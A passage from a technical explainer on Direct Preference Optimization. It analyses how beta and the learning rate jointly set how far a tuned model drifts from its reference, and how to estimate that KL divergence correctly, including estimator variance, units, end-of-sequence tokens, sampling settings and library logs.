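Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each parameter changes by its gradient times the learning rate, so halving beta at first has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Kruzhilov checked this on the first logged step of several runs and found that the size of the gradient divided by beta stayed constant to within about 2% across betas from 0.0005 to 0.01. Most of the DPO variants he compares, including SimPO and cDPO, also have beta as a factor in the gradient.

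### The margin at which training stops

To get from gradients to a final margin, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the magnitude of the gradient drops below a tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance stands in for several things at once: noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate, and the limited number of steps. Setting the magnitude equal to $\tau$ and solving for the margin takes two lines:

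$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1 + e^{\beta\Delta} = \frac{\beta}{\tau}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals $\beta/2$. If $\beta$ is at most $2\tau$, the gradient never exceeds the tolerance $\tau$, so training never changes the model. Kruzhilov calls this range of $\beta$ the dead zone.

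With $\tau = 0.0006$, a beta of 0.001 lies in the dead zone, so the margin stays at zero. The stopping margin is 424 nats at a beta of 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The formula peaks at a beta of about $4.6\tau$, here 0.0028, where the margin is 464 nats. Above the peak, margins fall as beta rises, as in the usual account, but more slowly than the target margins from label agreement. Raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 divides the target by 10 but the stopping margin by only 5.4.

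The formula has the same form as the target margin under label smoothing, with a label error rate of $\tau/\beta$. Stopping early has the effect of treating 0.6% of the labels as wrong at a beta of 0.1, and 30% at a beta of 0.002. Most of the regularization at small betas therefore comes from early stopping.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on the 36,299 training pairs of the human preference dataset HelpSteer3. Each run made six passes over the data using plain SGD with a batch size of 24, and the peak learning rate was 0.0002 for every beta. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, which is a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measurements. The paper calls its measure "forward KL", but it is an average over the tuned model's own responses,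 which makes it the reverse KL.

| Beta | Stopping margin at $\tau$ = 0.0006 | Average margin on held-out pairs | KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

Under the usual account, the run at beta 0.0005 should have moved furthest. It ended among the closest to the reference, and the divergence peaked at betas of 0.0025 to 0.003. Between 0.002 and 0.01 the order is as expected, with 0.83 nats per token against 0.54. Over a 300-token answer, those figures come to about 250 and 160 nats. The difference is large next to the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.01 at both settings. (A figure caption in the paper gives five seeds per beta, while its table lists four for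 these two.)

The stopping formula fits the shape of the results better than their size. Up to a beta of 0.075, the measured margins are between a quarter and a third of those the formula predicts. Part of the gap is expected, since the formula describes one undisputed pair and the measurement averages over pairs the model never trained on. The position of the peak doesn't test the formula, because Kruzhilov obtained $\tau$ from that position. He describes the agreement between his two estimates of $\tau$ as a check of internal consistency, since both come from the same sweep.

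The formula is weakest in the dead zone, where it predicts no movement from the reference. At a beta of 0.001, which is in this zone, the model still ended 0.35 nats per token from the reference, or about 100 nats over a 300-token answer. Kruzhilov accepts that noisy updates can move the model there.

For someone choosing a beta, the most useful result of the sweep is that the reversal occurred outside the standard range of 0.01 to 0.2. Within that range, the divergence fell steadily from 0.54 to 0.019 nats per token as beta rose, so a practitioner who tried only those values, with this learning rate and number of steps, would have seen nothing to contradict the usual account.

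The evidence is also narrow. The paper is a single-author preprint, and it covers only LoRA training of models with 2.7 to 4 billion parameters. Kruzhilov says that larger models and full fine-tuning still need to be checked.

### Moving the peak with the learning rate and the number of steps

The peak's position depends on the learning rate $\eta$ through $\tau$. One SGD step changes a pair's margin by about $\eta\,g^2\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $g$ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the network's parameters. If training stalls when this change falls below some noise level, then $\tau$ is that noise level divided by $\eta g^2$, so doubling the learning rate halves $\tau$.

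Halving $\tau$ from 0.0006 to 0.0003 raises the stopping margin from zero to 847 nats at a beta of 0.001, but only from 51 to 58 nats at a beta of 0.1. The learning rate therefore has a much larger effect at small betas. Halving $\tau$ also moves the peak in the margin down to a beta of about 0.0014. Cutting the original learning rate tenfold would instead move the peak up to 0.028, inside the standard range.

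Another of Kruzhilov's sweeps fits this pattern. He trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, with a learning rate five times as high. A beta of 0.001 separated held-out pairs better than a beta of 0.01, the reverse of the result on HelpSteer3. This is weak support because the model and the data changed along with the learning rate.

The length of training can produce a peak even without a tolerance. Adding up the changes over all steps while holding $g$ fixed gives

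$$\Delta + \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}-1}{\beta} = g^2\beta H$$

where $H$ is the sum of the learning rates over the run. In the HelpSteer3 sweep $H$ was about 0.91, and Kruzhilov estimates $g$ at about 250 early in training. Solving the equation for a beta of 0.001 gives a margin of 28 nats, and the measured average was 28. The runs in the supposed dead zone therefore look like slow runs that ended early.

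In this equation the margin is largest where $\beta\Delta = 2$, at a beta of about $2.9/(g\sqrt{H})$. At smaller betas, the run ends while the margin is still rising at nearly its full rate. At larger betas, the logistic factor has already made the gradient small by the end of the run. Taking four times as many steps at the same learning rate halves the beta at which the margin peaks. With unlimited steps that beta goes to zero, and the usual account holds at every beta.

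The equation does not predict the peak accurately. For the HelpSteer3 sweep it puts the peak at a beta of 0.012, about four times too high. It assumes one pair and a constant $g$, but Kruzhilov's estimate of $g$ rose from 250 to more than 360 within the first pass over the data. At a beta of 0.002 the equation gives 55 nats, compared with a measured 122, and at 0.01 it gives 162, compared with 75.

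### Why loss curves cannot reveal the divergence

Teams usually monitor a DPO run by its loss on held-out pairs. The loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin, so runs with different betas can reach the same loss at very different margins.

This happened in the Kruzhilov SGD runs discussed earlier, which trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. One run used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005, so the product of beta and learning rate was the same in both. Under SGD, the change in a margin per step depends on that product and on $\beta\Delta$. Both runs therefore slow down near the same value of $\beta\Delta$. The run with the larger beta reached that value first, and the other caught up within one pass over the data.

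| After six passes over the data (four seeds) | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL (nats per token) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |

From the end of the first pass onward, the losses never differed by more than about 0.005, but the divergences differed about threefold and the win rates, judged by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by about 14 points. Runs with nearly the same loss curve can therefore produce models that differ widely in divergence and win rate. Because these runs differ in both beta and learning rate, the comparison cannot show which of the two caused the gap in quality.

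Ranking runs with different betas by loss can also give the wrong order of divergence. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the average margin was 28 nats at a beta of 0.001 and 15 nats at 0.2. A pair with the average margin has a loss of 0.68 at the smaller beta, barely below the 0.69 at which every run starts, and 0.05 at the larger. The divergence was 0.35 nats per token at the smaller beta and 0.019 at the larger. Picking the beta with the lowest validation loss favors large betas for the same reason.

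A partial fix is to compute the loss on held-out pairs with the same beta for every run. Kruzhilov uses a beta of 1 and leaves out the reference policy, which makes the losses comparable between runs. These losses closely follow the margin, so they are also a poor guide to the divergence. The runs at betas of 0.001 and 0.075 had nearly equal losses, 13.46 and 13.36, but their divergences were 0.35 and 0.07 nats per token.

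### A loss without the extra factor

Kruzhilov's remedy for the gradient scaling is to divide the DPO loss by beta and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Neither change affects which policy minimizes the loss. The first gradient now has a magnitude of ½ at every beta, and at any positive margin a smaller beta gives a larger gradient. The same stopping rule then gives a margin of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, so at a fixed learning rate, lowering beta always gives a larger margin, with no dead zone or peak.

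Under SGD, training on the normalized loss with a learning rate of $\beta\eta$ takes the same steps as training on the ordinary loss with $\eta$. Kruzhilov compared the two on HelpSteer3 with eight seeds each and found length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 55.5% and 54.7%, a difference well within the noise. He says this does not prove the two equivalent, and he does not claim that the normalized loss finds a better optimum or beats DPO with a well-tuned learning rate.

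It is convenient because someone can sweep beta at one learning rate without also changing the size of the first update, and because the loss values of different runs carry information about the margin. In a shorter, single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, final training losses that were nearly equal under the ordinary loss became −17.5 and −9.0.

The normalized loss also works at a beta of zero, where it reduces to $-\Delta/2$ and decreases without limit as the margin grows. That setting was the least stable in Kruzhilov's tests.

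### Why most DPO runs do not show the reversal

Most people fine-tune language models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, rather than plain SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size. If beta multiplies every gradient, it scales both the update and the estimate, so it cancels.

The cancellation is incomplete because Adam adds a small constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When beta is tiny, the gradients are so small that this constant dominates, and the updates shrink with beta again. For one UltraFeedback run, Kruzhilov estimates that the updates are halved at the start of training when beta is about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The standard range begins about 15,000 times higher. His AdamW sweeps also show a dead zone at very small betas, where runs at $10^{-6}$ or less stayed at the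 reference policy, while a run at 0.001 learned normally.

Ordinary DPO under AdamW should therefore behave much like the normalized loss, with beta affecting only the logistic factor. Kruzhilov's runs of the normalized loss with Adam agree with this. On HelpSteer3, the runs at betas of 0 and 0.002 learned the most aggressively and the run at 0.015 changed the least, as the usual account predicts. When the logistic factor shrinks for all pairs together, Adam also partly cancels the effect. A vanishing gradient then slows training less than it does under SGD, and the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps matter more.

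This helps reconcile the HelpSteer3 sweep with earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which the divergence fell as beta rose. They trained summarization models on preferences from a separate 11-billion-parameter model, varying beta from 0.01 to 100. They ran 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00003 and measured the KL divergence every 2,000 steps. The median divergence over training was lower at larger betas for DPO and the other losses they tried. At a beta of 0.01, DPO easily moved so far from the reference that the summaries got worse. At 100, it stayed so close to the reference that it had difficulty reaching the best quality.

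The two studies differ in the range of beta, the optimizer and the length of training, and each difference would make a reversal less likely in the summarization experiment:

- The lowest beta that Tang and colleagues tried, 0.01, is already well above the HelpSteer3 peak of 0.0025 to 0.003. Where the two ranges overlap, from 0.01 to 0.3, the divergence fell with beta in both studies.
- Their optimizer, Adafactor, also rescales updates by recent gradient size, so it should cancel most of beta's effect on speed.
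- They took more than twice as many steps as the HelpSteer3 runs and did not let the learning rate decay, which gave small betas more time to catch up.

The range of beta alone is enough to remove the contradiction. How much the other two matter is unknown, because neither paper ran the same sweep of ordinary DPO with both kinds of optimizer. If the mechanism is right, the divergence in an AdamW sweep would keep rising as beta fell to 0.0005, given enough steps.

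The summarization results also show that beta only loosely determines the divergence, even where changing beta moves the divergence in the expected direction. When Tang and colleagues plotted every checkpoint by divergence and quality, the groups for neighboring betas overlapped. They conclude that a model trained with a given beta can probably reach a chosen divergence if it trains for the right number of steps. In their experiment, beta therefore sets the path a model follows during training, and the step count determines how far along that path it gets.

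*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats beta as the strength of the KL penalty and chooses it separately for each pair during training. At every step, the method estimates how the model would rank the pair if beta were slightly higher or lower, and uses the value that separates the two responses more clearly. The estimate treats the current model as the best available approximation to the optimal policy for the current beta. This approximation is poor early in training because the model starts as the reference policy, which is the optimum for an infinite beta, whatever beta the loss uses.

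Lee and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on human preference data at several betas to compare quality with KL divergence. They report that their method gives a better trade-off than one that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model. That result concerns the quality each method achieves at a given divergence, so it can hold even if their beta doesn't determine how much divergence a run reaches.

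## Measuring the KL divergence between a tuned model and its reference

Measuring the KL divergence that a DPO run has reached requires responses generated by the trained model, because neither beta nor the loss curve gives its value. The measurement takes a few lines of code, but small implementation choices can change the result several-fold or even change its sign.

### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training and resemble those the model will receive in use. The KL divergence is defined for each prompt separately, so the reported figure is an average over prompts and depends on which ones went in.
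2. Sample one complete response to each prompt from the tuned model. The sampling temperature, which divides the model's logits before they become probabilities, must be 1. Top-p and top-k sampling, which discard unlikely tokens, must be off, and so must any repetition penalty. The response should run until the model emits its end-of-sequence token.
3. Compute the log-probability of each response under the tuned model and under the reference policy. Each is a sum over the response's tokens, including the end-of-sequence token and excluding the prompt and any padding.
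4. Subtract the second log-probability from the first to get the log-ratio, and average the log-ratios over all responses.
5. Report the average with a confidence interval, the set of prompts, the length limit and the unit.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* includes a short code sketch that samples from the policy, scores the sampled tokens under both models and subtracts the two summed log-probabilities. It says that a very large KL during training usually means a bug or a broken model. In a real implementation, the sampling settings need checking because many generation functions apply a temperature or top-p cutoff by default. Many also return the prompt together with the response, so the sum has to skip the prompt's tokens. A simple test is to load the reference policy in place of the tuned model, since every log-ratio should then be zero.

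### Why scoring the dataset's responses does not work

DPO training already computes log-ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, so it is tempting to average those. The result is a different quantity. If the dataset's responses come from some distribution $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\ell(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is how much closer the tuned model is to the data than the reference policy was. It can have either sign. When the reference policy wrote the responses, the first term is zero and the average is minus the forward KL.

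The earlier example with three responses shows how misleading this can be. One of the policies that minimized the DPO loss produced C 90% of the time, although the reference produces it only one time in a million. That policy's average log-ratio over the dataset's A–B pairs is −2.4, while its KL divergence from the reference is 12.1 nats.

In principle, weighting each reference sample by $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ corrects for not sampling from the tuned policy and gives an unbiased estimate. In the same example, 10,000 samples from the reference policy have a 99% chance of containing no C, in which case the weighted average is about −0.2. Otherwise, a single C with a weight of 900,000 raises the estimate above 1,200 nats. The weights are usable only when the two policies are close. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses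 them for samples from a slightly outdated copy of the model under training.

### Standard error and sample size

Averaging log-ratios over samples is called Monte Carlo estimation. With $M$ independent responses from the tuned model, the estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(y^{(m)}\big), \qquad y^{(m)} \sim \pi$$

Each term has the KL divergence as its expected value, so the average does too, and the estimator is unbiased. Variances of independent terms add, and dividing a sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$, so

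$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\big] = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}\big[\ell(y^{(m)})\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\ell(y)]}{M}$$

The standard error of the KL estimate is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by the square root of the number of responses. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 400 responses give a standard error of $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$ nat. An average of 40 nats would then have a 95% interval of about 38 to 42. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many responses.

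That calculation assumes a fresh prompt for every response. Some prompts have a higher divergence than others, and several responses to one prompt share that prompt's level. With $P$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{PK}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation of the divergence across prompts and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ that of the log-ratio for a given prompt. Suppose these are 12 and 16 nats, which combine to the same overall 20. With 400 prompts and one response each, the standard error is 1 nat. With 50 prompts and eight responses each, it is 1.9 nats for the same number of responses. Someone who treated those 400 responses as independent would report an interval about half as wide as it should be. To compare two checkpoints, it helps to use the same prompts for both, because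 much of the variation between prompts then cancels in the difference.

### Negative estimates and missed responses

An estimate of the KL divergence can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. The log-ratio is negative for every response that the tuned model is less likely to write than the reference policy, and a small sample may contain too many of those responses. In the earlier two-response example at beta 1, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and the true divergence is 0.11 nats. The average log-ratio is negative about 27% of the time with 10 samples and less than 1% of the time with 100. A negative result from a correct script therefore means that the divergence is small compared with the standard error.

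Rare responses with very large log-ratios cause a less visible error. Suppose one in 1,000 of the tuned model's responses collapses into repetitive text that the reference policy would almost never write, with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. These responses add 1 nat to the KL divergence. A sample of 400 contains none of them 67% of the time, and when it contains one, that response adds 2.5 nats to the estimate. The estimator is unbiased, but most single runs come out too low. The standard error does not reflect this error, because it is computed from the same sample that lacks the rare response. Reading the few responses with the largest log-ratios is a useful check, since one or two outliers may account for much of the average.

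### Computing each next-token divergence exactly

Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$, so that a response's log-ratio is the sum of the $\ell_t$. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far, $y_{<t}$:

$$D_t = \sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

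The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. For a fixed prefix, $D_t$ is the average of $\ell_t$ over the next token. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} D_t\Big]$$

The KL divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the next-token divergences along responses sampled from the tuned model. Terms after the end-of-sequence token are zero because the response has ended.

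Amini and colleagues use this to build an estimator. They sample responses from the tuned model as before, but replace the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact $D_t$. The model already computes the full distribution over the vocabulary at every position to pick a token. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional average is called Rao-Blackwellization. The estimate is unbiased by the chain rule, and it can never be negative because each $D_t$ is itself a KL divergence.

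The variance takes more care. Write $\ell_t = D_t + \xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the luck of the draw at position $t$ and averages zero for any prefix. At a single position, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell_t] = \mathrm{Var}[D_t] + \mathbb{E}[\xi_t^2] \;\ge\; \mathrm{Var}[D_t]$$

so the exact divergence never varies more than the log-ratio it replaces. For a whole response, the terms also interact:

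$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\Big] = \mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}[\xi_t^2] + 2\sum_{t<s}\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_t, D_s)$$

The other covariances vanish because the prefix already fixes $D_t$ and everything before it. The last term remains because the token drawn at position $t$ influences later divergences. The new estimator's variance is no larger than plain Monte Carlo's if this term is zero or positive, but it is larger if the term is negative enough.

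Amini and colleagues state, without this condition, that the Rao-Blackwellized estimate never has larger variance than the Monte Carlo estimate. Their proof introduces independent draws for the different positions but later treats them as a single draw, which loses the covariance term. A two-token example shows that the condition is needed. Suppose the tuned model writes "ac" or "bc" with probability one half each. The reference policy starts with "a" 80% of the time and follows it with "c" a quarter of the time. It starts with "b" 20% of the time and always follows it with "c". Both responses then have a reference probability of 0.2 and a log-ratio of 0.92, so one Monte Carlo sample gives the exact KL divergence. The exact divergence at the first token is 0.22. At the second token it is 1.39 after "a" and 0 after "b", so the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is either 1.61 or 0.22. Its average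 is correct, but its variance is larger than that of the Monte Carlo estimate, which is zero.

The example is contrived, and the variance did fall in Amini and colleagues' experiment. They used DPO to tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, toward positive film reviews. They then drew 4,000 responses from the tuned model for each of 512 prompts, which were the first 2 to 8 tokens of real reviews.

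| Responses per estimate | Monte Carlo | Rao-Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.11 |
| 5 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures are in nats per response, with their standard deviations. The standard deviation fell by about a third and the variance by about half, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. These standard deviations reflect only the sampling of responses, since the prompts stayed the same. The method does not reduce the variation between prompts, which made up more than 80% of the variance in the earlier example with 50 prompts.

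For $M$ responses of $N$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, plain Monte Carlo adds on the order of $MN$ operations to the sampling and the new estimator adds $MNV$. Producing the next-token probabilities already takes $MNV$ times the width of the network, so the new estimator doesn't change the order of the total computation. Memory and access to the probabilities matter more in practice. Storing both models' distributions for a 300-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 240 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so a script should compute each $D_t$ and discard the probabilities. The method also needs the complete distribution from both models, so it can't use serving software that returns only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

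Exact next-token divergences help only partly with rare responses. If the tuned model starts producing repetitive text once in 1,000 responses, $D_t$ includes the small chance of the token that starts the repetition, but the hundreds of improbable tokens that follow enter the estimate only if a sampled response contains them. Amini and colleagues also derive a version of the estimator for the gradient of the KL divergence, which is useful for methods that penalize the divergence during training.

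### Other estimators and their biases

Plain Monte Carlo ignores something the experimenter knows, namely the exact probability of each sampled response. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, from a 1952 method for survey samples, makes use of it. Let $S$ be the set of distinct responses in the sample. The estimator is

$$\sum_{y \in S}\frac{\pi(y)}{1-(1-\pi(y))^M}\,\ell(y)$$

The denominator is the chance that a response with probability $\pi(y)$ appears at least once in $M$ draws. Each response counts only if it appears, with weight $\pi(y)$ divided by that chance, so it contributes $\pi(y)\,\ell(y)$ on average and the estimator is unbiased.

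This estimator works well when there are few possible responses. In the two-response example with ten samples, its standard deviation is 0.04 nats, compared with 0.14 for Monte Carlo. For text, any one long response is so improbable that the denominator is almost exactly $M\pi(y)$. Every response then has a weight of $1/M$, which makes the estimator the same as Monte Carlo. Amini and colleagues found the same standard deviations for the two, to the last digit they report.

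The blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators that need only the log-ratio of each sample, and tests them on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL divergence.

| Estimator | Value for one sample | Bias, true KL 0.005 | SD, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | SD, true KL 0.5 |
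|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $\ell$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | $\frac{1}{2}\ell^2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| $k_3$ | $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

Schulman compares three ways to estimate the KL divergence from the tuned model's samples, using the log-ratio $\ell$ of the tuned model's probability to the reference's. The first, $k_1 = \ell$, is plain Monte Carlo. When the distributions are close, about half its samples are negative and its standard deviation can be 20 times the KL divergence. The second, $k_2 = \ell^2/2$, is never negative and has almost no bias at that distance, because its average agrees with the KL divergence to second order near zero. The third, $k_3 = \ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$, adds to $k_1$ a term that averages zero, since $e^{-\ell}$ averages 1 over the tuned model's samples. Schulman concludes that $k_3$ seems strictly better than $k_2$.

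Those results hold for close distributions, but a DPO model's distribution over whole responses is often far from the reference policy's. The average of $k_2$ is half the sum of the squared KL divergence and the variance of the log-ratio. If the KL divergence is 40 nats and the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 20 nats, $k_2$ averages 1,000 nats, 25 times the true value.

On such a model, $k_3$ fails in a different way. For nearly every response that the tuned model writes, $e^{-\ell}$ is close to zero, and the few responses that bring its average up to 1 almost never appear in a sample. A typical estimate is therefore about 1 nat too low, and an occasional one is far too high. On the film-review model, $k_3$ averaged 6.28 nats, against 6.76 for the other estimators, and its standard deviation across single responses was 2.54, against 0.16 for the others. The gap of 0.48 between the averages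 means that the sampled values of $e^{-\ell}$ averaged 0.52 instead of 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability, but undersampling of rare responses would also lower the estimate. They attribute the high variance to negative reviews, which the reference policy often wrote and the tuned model hardly ever writes.

They also tried replacing the extra term's weight of 1 with the optimal weight, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions divided by the variance of $e^{-\ell}$. Because that variance is so large, the optimal weight is near zero, and the result was no better than plain Monte Carlo.

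$k_2$ and $k_3$ are safer on single tokens than on whole responses, because most single-token log-ratios are small. For a fixed prefix, $k_3$ is an unbiased estimate of the next-token divergence $D_t$, so summing it over the tokens of a response gives an unbiased estimate of the full-response divergence.

### Units, length limits and end-of-sequence tokens

Some published divergences are per response and others are per token, and the two differ by a factor of hundreds for long answers. In one experiment on limiting the divergence, the figure was 44.9 nats per response, and responses had at most 53 tokens. That is at least 0.85 nats per token, and more if the average response was shorter than the limit. The HelpSteer3 run at beta 0.002 reached 0.83 nats per token, which would add up to about 250 nats over a 300-token answer. The two models are therefore about equally far from their references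 per token, although 250 is more than five times 44.9.

Per-token divergence can be averaged in two ways. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 190 tokens and a log-ratio of 19 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.145 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.55, because the short response counts as much as the long one. The average per response is 14.5 nats. A change in the mix of short and long responses can therefore change one of these figures without changing the others. Reporting the divergence per response together with the average length avoids this ambiguity.

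Limiting responses to $N$ tokens gives a lower bound on the full divergence, because by the chain rule it leaves out the next-token divergences after token $N$, none of which can be negative. If the models differ by 0.2 nats per token and responses average 300 tokens, the full divergence is 60 nats, while a limit of 100 tokens gives about 20. Two models measured under the same limit are still not quite comparable if one has learned to write longer answers, because more of its divergence lies past the limit. A model will probably reach the limit less often if its training subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of responses that never produce an end-of-sequence token, as recommended in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for the company's PPO code.

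The sum should include the end-of-sequence token because the decision to stop is part of the response. Suppose tuning has made responses shorter, so that at some position the model stops with probability 0.9 where the reference policy would stop with probability 0.01. The log-ratio at that position is 4.5 for responses that stop and −2.3 for those that continue. Weighted by their frequency, these add 3.8 nats to the divergence. A script that leaves out end-of-sequence tokens counts only the responses that continue and records −0.2.

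The sum of log-probabilities must leave out padding tokens, which software adds to the end of shorter responses so that all responses in a batch have the same length. Neither model had to predict these tokens, so their log-probabilities are arbitrary. A response that hits the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, and adding one would score a decision to stop that the model did not make.

### Sampling settings

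Many evaluations use a temperature below 1 or top-p sampling because the answers are usually better. Responses sampled that way come from a different distribution, so averaging the ordinary log-ratio over them does not give the KL divergence.

The size and direction of the error depend on where the models differ. Suppose the next token has three options, to which the tuned model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes the third option. The table shows the average log-ratio with and without that option for two possible reference policies.

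| Reference probabilities | Full sampling (the KL) | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.75, 0.249, 0.001 | 0.37 | −0.10 |

In the first row, tuning raised the probability of the most likely token, and cutting the tail exaggerates the change. A temperature of 0.7 has nearly the same effect there. In the second row, tuning raised the probability of a token that the reference policy hardly ever chose, and top-p sampling hides that change. More samples won't fix the negative result, because the average converges to −0.10.

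One could also apply the cutoff to both models and score the responses with the truncated probabilities. This gives the KL divergence between the models as people use them, which may be more relevant for some purposes. It is infinite whenever the tuned model generates a token that the cutoff removes from the reference policy, so it needs separate handling and a separate name.

In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict a mathematics model's later checkpoints from an early one. They measured KL divergence on 500 test problems with eight responses to each, following an evaluation protocol that samples at a temperature of 0.7. The divergence was 12.69 for the unmodified early checkpoint and 0.67 for their prediction, a large enough gap to rank the two convincingly. The 12.69 depends on these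 settings, however, so it should not be tabulated with values measured at a temperature of 1. It also compares two checkpoints, so it isn't a distance from the reference policy.

### What training libraries log

A standard DPO run logs no KL divergence. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an older page for the widely used training library TRL, lists four reward metrics: the average reward of the preferred responses, the average reward of the rejected ones, the difference between them, and how often the preferred response has the higher reward. These are DPO's implicit rewards, computed on responses from the dataset. Hugging Face's newer *TRL documentation* defines the two average rewards in the same way. Dividing them by beta gives average log-ratios, so a logged reward of −2 for preferred responses at beta 0.1 means −20 nats. If both rewards fall steeply, probability is leaving the dataset's responses.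 The logs don't show where it went, which is a reason to measure the KL divergence.

Scales can differ even within one log. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, written for its Tinker training service, shows a sample log with a reward of 0.0536 for preferred responses and 0.0322 for rejected ones. The difference is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that, as if it had been multiplied by a beta of 0.1 a second time. The logged loss of 0.684 is consistent with a scaled margin of 0.0215, whereas an average scaled margin of 0.0021 would give a loss of at least 0.692.

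PPO libraries log the KL divergence from the reference policy because it is part of the objective, but they also log a second KL. In TRL's PPO code, `objective/kl` compares the current policy with the reference policy, while `policy/approxkl_avg` compares the policy before and after an update, and the documentation warns that the two are not the same. The second metric is used to check that individual updates are not too large, and it can stay small throughout a run that ends far from the reference. *Training Metrics*, from the reinforcement learning library RLinf, describes a metric named `approx_kl` that also compares the old and new policies. Drawing conclusions about beta or lambda from an "approximate KL" in a training log therefore requires knowing which two models it compares.

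The natural unit for the first metric is nats per response, because TRL's penalty sums the per-token KL over the whole response before multiplying by the coefficient. The metric is computed on the current batch of training responses, which share the run's length limit and sampling settings. With a batch of 64 and a standard deviation of 20 nats, each logged value has a standard error of 2.5 nats, so small changes between steps mean little.

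Amini and colleagues point out a further discrepancy inside the PPO update. A batch of responses comes from the policy as it was before the update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and open-source libraries keep using the log-ratio of that older policy while the parameters change. The result estimates the KL divergence from the reference minus a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

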